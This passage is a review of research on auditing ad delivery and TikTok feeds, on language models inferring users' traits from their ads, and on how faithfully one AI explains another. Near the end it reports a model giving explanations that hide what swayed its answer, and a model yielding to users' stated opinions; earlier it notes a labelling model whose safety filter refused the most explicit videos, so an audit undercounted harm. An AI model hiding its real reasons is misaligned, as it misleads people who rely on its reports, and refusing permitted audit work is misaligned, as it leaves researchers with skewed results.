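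The researchers found similar skews in job ads. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so they used North Carolina voter records, which list it. They built audiences in which the white and Black voters lived in different regions, then used Facebook's regional figures to work out how many of each group had seen the ad.

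The advertiser's choices can't explain these differences, because they were the same for every ad. Even a complete and accurate list of them would be identical for the lumber job and the cashier job. Something in Facebook's delivery optimisation must have treated the ads differently, and the predicted response rates are an obvious candidate.

To narrow down the cause, Ali and colleagues made some ad images almost completely transparent, so that they looked blank to people but software could still read them. Facebook continued to deliver the ads with stereotypically male images to more men. Viewers could hardly have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images itself. Ads with larger daily budgets also reached a higher proportion of women, which suggests that competition from other advertisers made women more expensive to reach.

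Job ads may reach men and women unevenly because the jobs require qualifications that one group is more likely to have. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, therefore compared ads for two similar jobs, delivering for Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers were mostly women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's ad than for the Instacart ad, while LinkedIn showed no such difference. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), the same researchers found that Meta showed ads for some for-profit universities to relatively more Black users than ads for comparable public universities.

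These studies give the best outside evidence that delivery optimisation has effects of its own. But they measure who saw an ad overall, not why any one person saw it. A man who saw the lumber ad might have seen it because of his gender, his browsing or a lack of rival bids that morning.

### How much of a TikTok feed comes from past behaviour

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many of TikTok's recommendations follow from what a user has already done. The data came from real users who had requested their records from TikTok under European data protection law and donated them to researchers. Of 347 donors, 220 had histories of at least 1,000 videos.

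The researchers labelled a video as *exploiting* the user's interests if it met any of seven conditions, most of which linked it to the user's earlier behaviour. One condition was that the video shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end. They labelled all other videos as *exploration*, meaning that TikTok was trying out something new.

Slightly more than half of the videos counted as exploiting. Some of these matches were accidental, because popular hashtags appear on so many videos. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still met a condition for exploiting. They concluded that TikTok exploited users' interests in 30% to 50% of the first 1,000 videos. The arithmetic supports a figure in the lower half of that range. If a share q of videos is personalised and 20% of the rest match by accident, then q + 0.2 × (1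 − q) = 0.5, so q is about 38%.

Vombatkere and colleagues suggest that platforms could use their method to write explanations, such as telling a user that they had liked 20 of the last 50 videos with a sports hashtag. An outside explainer with donated data could produce the same sentence, which would accurately describe the user but might not explain the recommendation. If half of a feed matches by these rules and a fifth would match anyway, many of the matches are coincidences, and the method can't be used to identify which ones.

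Vombatkere and colleagues also compared the quarter of users with the most exploiting videos to the quarter with the fewest. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. Videos from creators the user followed made up 30% of the feed in the first group and 2% in the second. They concluded that liking and following are the main drivers of personalisation. The comparison is partly circular, because likes and follows were among the conditions used to label videos. Someone who likes more videos gives the method more opportunities to find a match, even if TikTok does not use the likes.

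### "Not interested" on cloned accounts

An experiment avoids this circularity by changing one action and leaving the rest of the history unchanged. That is hard to do on a live platform, but Kaplan and colleagues did it on TikTok. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about the videos one account had watched, then sent equivalent messages from new accounts. These *clones* had the same viewing history without having watched anything. In a check, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

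Kaplan and colleagues first trained each account on one of three topics by searching for it and then watching every related video in the feed. After 200 videos, the chosen topic made up 44.5% of the feed on cooking and sports betting accounts and 38% on fitness accounts. On untrained accounts, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed and the other two topics 1.5% each.

They then cloned a cooking account six times and split the clones into three pairs. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 recommendations on the two clones that kept watching them, 16% on the two that skipped them, and 4.75% on the two that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an untrained account, even though those two clones watched each cooking video before pressing the button, and watching a video normally leads TikTok to show more like it.

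Kaplan and colleagues then ran five full experiments for each topic. After showing disinterest for 200 videos, some clones went back to watching the topic while others kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a *relapse* if the clone that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than its counterpart.

| Topic | "Not interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not interested" |
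|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The word "relapse" may make this sound worse than it is. The clones stopped pressing the button and also watched every video on the topic that appeared, and a user who did that might want more of them. Still, a feed that responds to a moment of weakness is a real problem for someone trying to stop gambling. With only five runs per topic, the differences between topics are uncertain.

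The experiment could detect much smaller effects than the "See less" test on Facebook because it recorded 200 videos per account in each phase and compared accounts with identical histories. Cloning is also the closest outsiders have come to testing a counterfactual on a live platform. But clones with identical histories don't receive identical videos, so the experiment can show a change in the proportion of cooking videos but not why the platform chose a particular one.

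### Why the findings expire

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months trying to repeat earlier TikTok audits, mainly the one by Vombatkere and colleagues and a 2022 study by Boeker and Urman. Some of the obstacles came from the audits themselves. The published code for one lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code didn't work. The papers left out details such as how long a bot should watch a video. In some earlier set-ups, bots watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos, which could have given TikTok the opposite signal to the one the researchers intended.

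TikTok created other obstacles. About one in four items in the feed was now an ad and one in twenty a livestream, so the bots had to handle both. The web page's structure also changed several times during the study. TikTok banned five bots towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up there. They suspect that part of the trouble came from faulty proxy servers, some of which were in the wrong country.

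The results had changed too. The feeds of two bots that behaved identically were 35% similar in 2022, measured by hashtags, but only 10% similar by early 2025. The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos did. They also found that watching a video four times had a strong effect, while the earlier studies had found little additional effect from watching more than 75% of it.

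The repeat used different hashtags and new code, and the videos on the platform had also changed, so its results do not establish that TikTok had changed its algorithm. The choice of measure alone could alter a finding. Bots in different countries looked very different when compared by the proportion of hashtags their videos had in common, but fairly similar when a single shared hashtag counted as a match.

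The most serious problem was that TikTok may have ignored the bots' likes and follows. Its records contained nearly all the videos the bots had watched but, for most accounts, no likes or follows. The same thing happened when people used TikTok's website by hand, but likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected.

This could explain why watching seemed to matter most in 2025, but it also casts doubt on another result. Bots that liked videos on certain topics saw fewer videos on those topics at first, then many more after about 1,000 videos. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that TikTok was exploring before it settled on the user's interests. But if TikTok never registered the likes, something else must have caused the change. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the phone app, although they too measured TikTok at only one point.

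### Bots, donors and a single user

Sock puppets resemble people only in the behaviour that researchers give them. Those in the TikTok cloning study watched one topic, never liked or shared anything, and rejected unwanted videos more persistently than most people would. AdFisher's browsers began with no history. Websites about substance abuse also cover other subjects, so a simulated interest may include more than the researchers intended.

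Vombatkere and colleagues ran five bots that watched, skipped, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities. Of the videos shown to the bots, 31% met the study's conditions for exploiting interests, compared with over half for real users. Random behaviour gives a recommender little to learn from, so an audit that relies on such bots could underestimate how personalised a human's feed is.

Data donation solves this problem because the histories are real. It can also capture years of use, including likes, searches and follows, without getting anyone banned. The 347 donors' records covered 9.2 million video views, which no team of bots is likely to match. But people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't. TikTok's files also identified videos only by number, so the researchers had to look up the details separately, and by then about 800,000 of the 4.9 million videos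 had been deleted or made private.

Donated records also lack a comparison. They show that someone who liked football videos later received more of them, but not what that person would have received without the likes. Researchers could combine the two methods by copying a donor's history into several accounts and changing one part of it in each. XRay did something like this with a user's emails, and the TikTok clones suggest it may be possible with viewing histories. Friends, location and activity on other websites would be harder to copy.

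Even a perfect experiment would measure an average effect. In AdFisher's gender experiment, which used equal numbers of simulated men and women, the most common coaching ad reached 402 of the men and 60 of the women. Because the experiment assigned genders to browsers at random, about 60 of the men would probably have seen the ad if they had been set to female. That leaves at least 342 of the 402, or 85%, who saw it because of the gender setting, assuming that one browser's setting didn't affect another's ads.

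So if a man in that experiment asked why he saw the ad, "because you are listed as male" would have been right at least 85% of the time. That is far better than a plausible guess, though nobody could tell him whether he was an exception. Most effects are much weaker. If an ad reached 100 men and 90 women, the same reasoning would show only that gender mattered for at least 10 of the 100 men, and the experiment would provide almost no information about any one of them.

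## Language models that read a user's ads and recommendations

Experiments on live platforms require a research team and many accounts, but a person wondering about an ad usually has only their own feed. A language model can read that feed in seconds and offer a reason for every item in it. Some researchers have asked a model to work out who a user is from the ads they saw. Others have trained a model to explain a recommender the researchers could also inspect.

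### Guessing who someone is from their ads

In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested how much a language model could tell about people from their Facebook ads alone. Australian volunteers had shared these ads with the Australian Ad Observatory research project between 2021 and 2023. After removing very short and very long browsing sessions, and people with fewer than three sessions, the researchers had 435,314 ad views from 891 users. They checked the model's guesses against the volunteers' answers to a questionnaire.

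The model worked in three stages, with no training on the volunteers' data:

1. It looked at the pictures and text of each ad. It wrote a caption, described the ad's style, chose from 45 standard product categories, and listed any brands, products or places.
2. It read the descriptions of all the ads in one session, in order. It guessed the user's gender, age, income, education, employment and preferred political party, and summarised its reasons. A gap of more than 389 seconds between ads marked the start of a new session.
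3. It read the summaries of all the user's sessions and made a final guess about each attribute.

In the last stage, the model received only its own earlier summaries, not the ads. This kept the text short enough to process, but a stereotype in the summaries could carry over into the final guess. Human checkers judged 99 of 100 ad captions correct.

For the full dataset, Chen and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared it with a rule that always gives the most common answer among Australians, according to the census or, for party preference, an election study. The table also includes a harder comparison, calculated from the make-up of the sample, with a rule that always gives the most common answer among the volunteers.

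| Attribute | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Most common answer in the population | Most common answer among the volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Employment | 62.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Education | 44.9% | 21.8% | 42.0% |
| Party | 39.9% | 3.1% | 37.2% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9.1% | 9.3% | 16.5% |

The population rule did badly on gender because it guessed "female" for everyone, and most of the volunteers were men. Guessing "male" every time would have been right for 63.5% of them, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For party preference, the rule guessed the Liberal–National Coalition, which only 28 of the 891 volunteers preferred.

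For an outside explainer, the last column is the more useful benchmark because it better tests whether ads distinguish one user from another. The population rule is a reasonable benchmark for someone who knows nothing about the volunteers. Gemini did clearly better than the last column's benchmark on gender and age, and somewhat better on employment. On party, it got only about 25 more people right than always guessing Labor would have. On income, it did worse than always choosing the most common bracket.

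Gemini's strongest result was for age, where its guesses were off by 0.85 of a bracket on average. Most brackets covered ten years, and always guessing 45 to 54 would have been off by 1.63 brackets. For income, Gemini was off by 2.73 brackets, compared with about 3.07 for always guessing the middle bracket, so the ads contained only a little information about what people earned.

Accuracy rewards a model for favouring common answers, so Chen and colleagues also report macro F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the model's guesses of that category that are right with the share of the category's members that it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores, giving small categories the same weight as large ones. On party, Gemini scored 23.9%, compared with about 11% for always guessing Labor and about 17% for picking at random among the five options, so the ads did reveal something about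 politics. On education, Gemini's 34.1% was hardly better than the roughly 33% expected from random guessing.

### Single sessions and newer models

Chen and colleagues tried five other models on a sample of 100 sessions, each with about seven ads, and asked six people to make the same guesses. The newest models were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, so the study covers no models released in 2026.

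The newer models were better at recognising gender. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%, compared with 74% for the people and 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 51% on education and 53% on employment, compared with 34% and 38% for the people. The people would have scored about 42% on each by always answering "bachelor's degree" and "full-time work". The comparison between people and models is loose, though, because the people saw the ads as pictures while the models read the written descriptions.

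No model guessed users' party more accurately than always answering Labor, which would have scored about 37%. GPT-5 scored 25%, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A hundred sessions are too few to show small differences, but a handful of ads may also contain little evidence of how someone votes. If so, a better model would not help much.

Reading a feed this way is cheap. Gemini 2.0 Flash processed 100 sessions in a little over two minutes for about 18 cents. A person took about two hours, which the researchers valued at $40. At the model's rate, describing and analysing all 63,864 sessions would cost about $114.

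### Who the user is and what the platform used

A language model can correctly guess a user's trait from an ad even if the platform did not use that trait to target the ad. Suppose Facebook shows an ad for fishing tackle to everyone who has watched fishing videos, which 8% of men and 2% of women have done. If the population has equal numbers of men and women, 80% of the people who see the ad are men. A language model that guesses "male" will usually be right, but if it tells these users that they saw the ad because they are men, it will always be wrong, since Facebook used only the videos they watched.

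Correct guesses don't show that the platform used any attribute. Always guessing "male" would have been correct for 63.5% of Chen and colleagues' volunteers even if Facebook had picked every ad at random. Gemini's better score suggests that the ads varied with gender, but the cause could be the videos users watched, the pages they liked, advertisers' choices or gender itself.

A platform can also use an attribute in a way that hides it from anyone reading the ads. For example, Meta corrects gender imbalances in who sees a housing ad. Those imbalances help decide who sees the ad, but the better Meta corrects them, the less the ad reveals about the viewer's gender.

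Chen and colleagues also checked the guesses against what volunteers said about themselves, not what Facebook had inferred about them. If Facebook wrongly inferred that a 60-year-old was 30 and showed her ads for first-time parents, a model that guessed "30" would match Facebook's inference but be marked wrong. Comparing the guesses with the attributes listed on each volunteer's settings page would better test whether the model can identify what Facebook inferred. Testing whether it can identify what the advertiser asked for would require researchers to plant ads with known targeting. Neither test would show why an ad won its slot.

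The study set out to measure a privacy risk, so none of this is a fault in it. But someone building an outside explainer could easily mistake its results for evidence that language models can explain targeting.

### Teaching a language model to imitate a recommender

A language model could get closer to a recommender's reasons if it learned from the recommender's own choices. Lei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *RecExplainer*, trained one to do this, making it a surrogate model that can also talk. Their target system was SASRec, a recommender that predicts the next item from the sequence of items a user has already chosen. The language model was Vicuna, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it in three ways:

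- In *behaviour alignment*, Vicuna reads the titles of the items in a user's history and learns to predict what SASRec would recommend. It also learns to rank items as SASRec does and to say whether SASRec expects the user to like an item.
- In *intention alignment*, Vicuna receives SASRec's internal representation of the user, a list of about 200 numbers, instead of the titles. A small added network converts these numbers into a form that Vicuna can process alongside words. Vicuna also learns to reconstruct the user's history from them.
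- In *hybrid alignment*, Vicuna receives both the titles and the numbers.

The researchers measured imitation by how often SASRec's top recommendation appeared among the language model's five best guesses. They then asked each version whether the user would like an item and why, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 3. These are the results for video games sold on Amazon:

| Version | SASRec's top pick in the model's five guesses | Explanation score |
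|---|---|---|
| Vicuna without this training | 0.3% | 2.07 |
| Behaviour alignment | 74.6% | 2.32 |
| Intention alignment | 84.4% | 1.67 |
| Hybrid alignment | 80.6% | 2.52 |

The version that learned only from SASRec's internal numbers imitated SASRec best but explained it worst. In one example, the user had bought some Xbox and Nintendo equipment, and the model justified its answer by inventing a keyboard and several controllers that were not in the user's history. SASRec compresses a history so heavily that this version could recover only about 12% of the items. It could predict what SASRec would do without being able to identify the purchases behind it. The results for films and Steam games followed the same pattern.

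The explanation scores may be unreliable. The scoring rules give zero to a wrong answer about whether SASRec would recommend the item. Untrained Vicuna was right only half the time on a similar task. At that accuracy, its average score could be no higher than about 1.5, but it scored 2.07. Lei and colleagues describe its answers as ambiguous, so GPT-4 may have given credit for answers without a clear yes or no. Human graders ranked the versions in the same order, but they used the same scale.

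The researchers also tested the explanations without relying on anyone's opinion, by training another model to predict SASRec's score for an item from the explanation's text alone. On the Amazon games data, the squared error was 1.28 with explanations from the hybrid version and 3.70 with those from untrained Vicuna. The hybrid explanations therefore contained information about SASRec's output, but much of it could lie in the opening "yes" or "no", which can be correct even when the reasons that follow are wrong.

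An outsider would need access to the platform's internal representations to copy the intention or hybrid version. Lei and colleagues trained the behaviour alignment version, which sounds more practical, on SASRec's rankings and scores for items they chose, but a social media user sees only the few items the platform selects.

### Reviews mistaken for reasons

Much of the research on explaining recommendations has trained models on customer reviews, assuming that if a guest praised a hotel's pool, "the pool is nice" explains why the hotel suited them. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) object that a review records the customer's opinion after the stay, which may have nothing to do with why the system recommended the hotel.

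In one example, a guest had enjoyed taking the boat into town to shop, but three of the six systems compared said little more than that the hotel's pool was nice. Some systems also repeated themselves often. On TripAdvisor data, only 5% of the sentences from one system, ERRA, were distinct, so each distinct sentence served about 20 explanations on average. Those sentences are unlikely to have stated what was decisive for each guest.

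FIRE starts from the recommender instead. A language model first extracts users' needs, such as quiet, and items' features, such as a large bathroom, from past reviews. A simple model uses these to predict whether a user will like an item, and SHAP measures how much each need or feature contributed to the prediction. A language model then turns the largest contributions into a sentence. Because this last step only puts given reasons into words, the language model has less room to make them up.

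Sani and colleagues scored each explanation by whether it mentioned the need and the feature found in the customer's real review. On TripAdvisor, FIRE named the need in the review 56% of the time, compared with 46% for the next best system. On Yelp, the two tied on needs, and the other system did slightly better on features. But if reviews don't show why a system recommended something, as Sani and colleagues argue, agreement with reviews can't show that an explanation is faithful.

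FIRE's design is the better reason to trust it, since the language model gets its list of factors to mention from SHAP. Even so, some of its explanations linked unrelated things, such as spacious bathrooms and a guest's wish for varied food. FIRE also explains a simple model that its developers built for the purpose. An outside explainer cannot run SHAP on Instagram, so it has no such list.

Readers are unlikely to notice when an explanation doesn't match how a recommender works. In a study with 326 participants by Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), *From latent factors to language*, people responded well even to explanations that the researchers knew did not reflect how their recommender worked. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, add that a model tuned to individual users may mention only an item's good points. Such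 an explanation could be biased even if every statement in it were true.

### Removing what an explanation mentions

RecPIE, the system that Wang and colleagues built for recommending places on Google Maps, makes the explanation part of the prediction. A language model writes one reason why a person might like a place and one reason why they might not. The recommender then uses both reasons, along with the person's history, to predict a rating. During training, the language model receives a reward of

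R = 1 / (1 + |ŷ − y|)

where ŷ is the predicted rating and y is the rating the person gave. A perfect prediction earns 1, and a prediction that is off by a full point earns 0.5. The model therefore learns to write reasons that help the recommender predict well, whether or not they sound convincing.

The researchers ran two tests of whether the explanations followed the predictions. In one, they deleted a place named in the explanation from the person's history, measured how far the predicted rating moved, and compared this with the effect of deleting a place the explanation didn't name. Deleting a named place moved RecPIE's prediction 1.71 times as much. The ratio was 1.49 for TallRec, a rival based on a language model. It was 1.04 for PETER, one of the systems trained to write reviews, so the places PETER named affected its predictions hardly more than the ones it left out.

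This is good evidence that RecPIE tends to name places that matter, but its explanations also give reasons why they matter. One explanation cited a person's earlier visits to a patisserie and a barbecue restaurant as evidence that a coffee shop's local character drew them to it. Deleting the patisserie visit can show that it affected the prediction, but not that local character played any part, because the recommender may have connected the patisserie and the coffee shop in some other way.

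In the other test, the researchers swapped one place in a person's history for one that someone else had visited, and had the system write a new explanation. If explanations reflect predictions, the swaps that change the prediction most should also change the explanation most. The correlation between the two changes was 0.798 for RecPIE and 0.801 for TallRec. RecPIE's correlation is high partly because its explanation feeds into its prediction, so a new explanation can change the rating by itself.

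Wang and colleagues treat both tests as conditions that a faithful explanation should meet, and they say RecPIE does not guarantee faithfulness. An outsider could not run either test on a social platform.

### Models that watch video feeds

Auditors can also use language models for the more modest task of recording what a feed contains. Hashtags are a poor guide to a video's content, and people cannot watch tens of thousands of clips. *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) used multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to analyse TikTok feeds. When a user showed an interest in a mainstream topic such as food or beauty care, TikTok recommended more and more similar videos. For war and mental health, the researchers found no evidence of "rabbit holes" that led to extreme content. Other findings about TikTok have quickly become outdated, so this one may not describe the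 app in late 2026.

In an audit of this kind, the model labels the videos in the feed, and the researchers' set-up has to supply the evidence of what caused the recommendations. Language models suit this labelling because a person can check their labels against the videos. The labels can still contain large errors, as *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) found in an audit of TikTok's mental health recommendations. When its labeller was given screenshots, a description of the picture, on-screen text, the caption and hashtags, it found every video about mental health, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were on that topic. Given only the caption and hashtags, it missed almost a quarter of the relevant videos, and only 23% of the videos it flagged were on topic. An explainer that read only captions would therefore often misdescribe what the user saw.

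*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compared models' labels with native speakers' labels on 300 videos before choosing a model. The audit simulated users of four ages in France, Italy and Sweden and collected 36,971 videos. The chosen model labelled a tenth of them. In a thesis on the same audit, Saffari (2026) reports that the model's safety filters made it refuse 1.1% of the videos. The refused videos were the most explicit, so the audit undercounted harmful content.

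The categories in these audits also come from the auditors rather than the platform. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) used software to sort TikTok videos into 100 groups, including football matches and influencers trying on new clothes, and described the groups whose theme was clear. TikTok's recommender may group videos quite differently. An explanation such as "You were shown this because you like fashion videos" may therefore rely on a category that only the explainer uses.

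### Instagram's summary of a user's interests

Some users can already read an AI-written summary of what a platform has inferred about them, but the platform itself writes it. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" for Reels, its short videos. According to Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025), the tool shows an AI-generated summary, such as "Lately you've been into creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation, and skateboarding", above a list of topics that the user can boost, mute or replace. According to an update to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the tool expanded to the Explore page in April 2026. It now also covers the main feed, worldwide in English. TikTok's "Manage Topics" is less personal, as Search Engine Land points out, because everyone chooses from the same broad categories, such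 as travel.

Instagram describes the list as the topics it "thinks" a user cares about, but the list doesn't explain why a particular video appeared. A user might see a skateboarding clip because skateboarding is on the list, because friends shared the clip, or because it was popular that day. The tool also covers recommendations, so it may reveal little about how Meta chooses ads.

The editing feature makes part of the summary testable. Researchers could add a topic to one of two cloned accounts and count the related videos each one receives, much as Kaplan and colleagues did with TikTok's "Not interested" button. A difference would show that the editing feature works, but not that the original summary was right, because a system that responds to a user's edits may not have used the listed topics before the edits.

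### The explainer's own profile of the user

An outside explainer needs a great deal of data about the user. It can't suggest that fishing videos led to an ad for fishing tackle unless it has a record of which videos the user watched. The more possible reasons it checks, the more of the user's history it needs. Chen and colleagues' results show that even a tool that stored only the ads a user saw would hold enough data to guess most people's gender and approximate age.

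The explanation can itself be sensitive. A sentence such as "You may be seeing this because you are out of work" creates a new written record of a private fact or a wrong guess about the user. The system that explains the targeting then holds a profile of the user, as the platform already does.

A user could paste an ad into a general chatbot and ask why it appeared, but the chatbot's operator may also sell ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) describes ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) reports that advertisers there can reach people through their prompts, email addresses and phone numbers. Asking ChatGPT about a worrying medical ad could therefore expose the user to more targeting, because the question is also a prompt.

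Running the language model on the user's own device would avoid sending the history anywhere. For RecPIE, Wang and colleagues used an open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, because they considered location histories too sensitive for models hosted by another company. A model of that size can run on a good personal computer, though it will read ads less well than the largest models.

This kind of privacy makes the explanations harder to support. A tool with access to only one person's feed cannot compare it with the feeds of people who differ in a single respect. XRay and the cloned TikTok accounts relied on such comparisons to find causes. Pooling many users' feeds would make these comparisons possible, but someone would have to hold all the feeds. Removing names would only partly protect users, because Gemini could still place the Australian volunteers within about one age bracket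 using ads without names.

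## Laboratory tests of one AI explaining another

Researchers who study language models in a laboratory can rerun a model with one thing changed as often as they like, which a tool that reads one user's feed cannot do. They can also plant a behaviour in a model and see whether another AI finds it.

### Prediction as a score

An explanation is useful if it helps someone predict what the target will do in a slightly different case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. A language model reads a case, such as the description of a heart patient, then gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it. A second model, the predictor, has to say how the first will answer a changed case, for example an older patient with the same symptoms. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score, called normalized simulatability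 gain, is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right about 70 changed cases in 100 without the explanation and 79 with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the predictor's 30 errors, so it scores 30%. A useless explanation scores zero, and a misleading one can score below zero. The formula subtracts the accuracy without the explanation because the predictor can often guess well from the target's first answer alone.

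The score depends on which changed cases the tester picks. In the earlier example, a fishing-tackle ad reached everyone who had watched fishing videos. If every changed case altered both the person's gender and the videos they watched, "because you are a man" would score as well as the true reason. Mayne and colleagues took their changed cases from real datasets and let at most two features differ, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

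One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with average scores from 11% to 36.5%. Scores depended heavily on the subject, with explanations scoring 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Someone who read only the first answer and its explanation could not have known that gender mattered.

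*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to odd behaviour in realistic conversations. An AI investigator picks out something unexpected a model did, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and collects 30 new responses to each edited prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

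Each experiment produces a claim that is either true or false, such as "renaming the inputs would change this behaviour". Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. It rated true claims about Gemma above false ones about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a capable outside model can often identify what affects another language model's behaviour just by reading the conversation.

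Gemma did no better with any of three tools that read its internal activity. The figure stayed at about 81%, and one of the tools cut it from 79% to 65% for another predictor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. The tool that describes activity in plain language produced an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims. Other kinds of inside access could still help, since a platform's auction logs would contain facts, such as rival bids, that no conversation reveals.

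### Whether a model explains itself best

If a model has some knowledge of its own workings that other models lack, an outside explainer is at a disadvantage. Researchers call the idea that models have such knowledge *privileged access*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among four core hypotheses in the study of how neural networks work internally.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found strong evidence for it. They ran experiments on a target model to obtain correct answers, then trained the target and other models to give those answers. There were three tasks:

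- *Feature description*: say what kind of text activates a given pattern inside the target, such as the names of cities.
- *Activation patching*: predict what the target will say after researchers replace part of its internal activity. If activity from a sentence about Rome replaces activity from one about Paris, "France" may become "Italy".
- *Input ablation*: predict whether the target's answer to a multiple-choice question will change if researchers remove a hint such as "Hint: A", and what the new answer will be.

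The table gives the average rating out of 100 for feature descriptions, and the percentage of exactly correct answers for the other two tasks.

| Task and target | Target, after training | Different model, after training | Target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Activation patching, Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0% |
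| Input ablation, Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9% |

A more capable explainer still described the target's features less well than the target did. Llama-3.1-70B, with almost nine times as many parameters as the target, scored 63.9 on feature descriptions. Its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the target's internal activity into the larger model's format. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, scored 77.0, as good as the target itself. Li and colleagues conclude that explainers do better the more their internal activity resembles the target's. On this task, then, similar models share the target's advantage.

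Mayne and colleagues found a much smaller advantage. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and compared the scores.

| Target's family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

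The differences are statistically reliable but amount to only about one extra correct prediction per 100, because predictors were already right about two-thirds of the time without any explanation. Explanations from the other family were nearly as useful, even though those models were explaining their own answers. Language models probably have similar reasons for judging that a patient has heart disease, so one model's reasons are a fair guess at another's.

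Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change Qwen's behaviour. They then did the same with examples of Llama's behaviour. In both cases, the model predicting the other's behaviour did as well as the model predicting its own.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different tasks. An explainer describing an internal feature has to read a list of numbers in the target's own format, which favours the target and models related to it. Karvonen and colleagues asked only about behaviour, which any model can learn from examples.

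The input ablation result is harder to reconcile, because it also concerns behaviour and involves the same two models. One likely reason is that Qwen can find the answer it would give without the hint by simply answering the question, while Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own. That shortcut is less useful for predicting how often a long, open-ended reply will contain some odd behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest two other possibilities. The effect may be fragile, since an earlier study of hints with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B didn't find it. Or a model may have to learn the target's general habits before self-knowledge becomes useful, and their varied examples may not have been enough to teach those habits.

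Even if privileged access exists, models don't seem to use it well without training. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues showed models a post about a personal dispute, with the user's own opinion of who was wrong added at the end. They asked a predictor whether the model's verdict would have been different without that opinion. In the table, "caught" is the share of cases where the opinion had mattered and the predictor said so. A false alarm is a case where the opinion had made little or no difference but the predictor said it had mattered.

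| Predictor | Qwen3-8B: caught | Qwen3-8B: false alarms | Qwen3.5-397B: caught | Qwen3.5-397B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, untrained | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The model itself, trained | 82% | 9% | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% | 12% | 32% | 3% |

The untrained models gave the same answer every time, so their self-reports were useless in this test. The outside model was much better at detecting the influence of the user's opinion, but it still missed two-thirds of the cases for the larger model.

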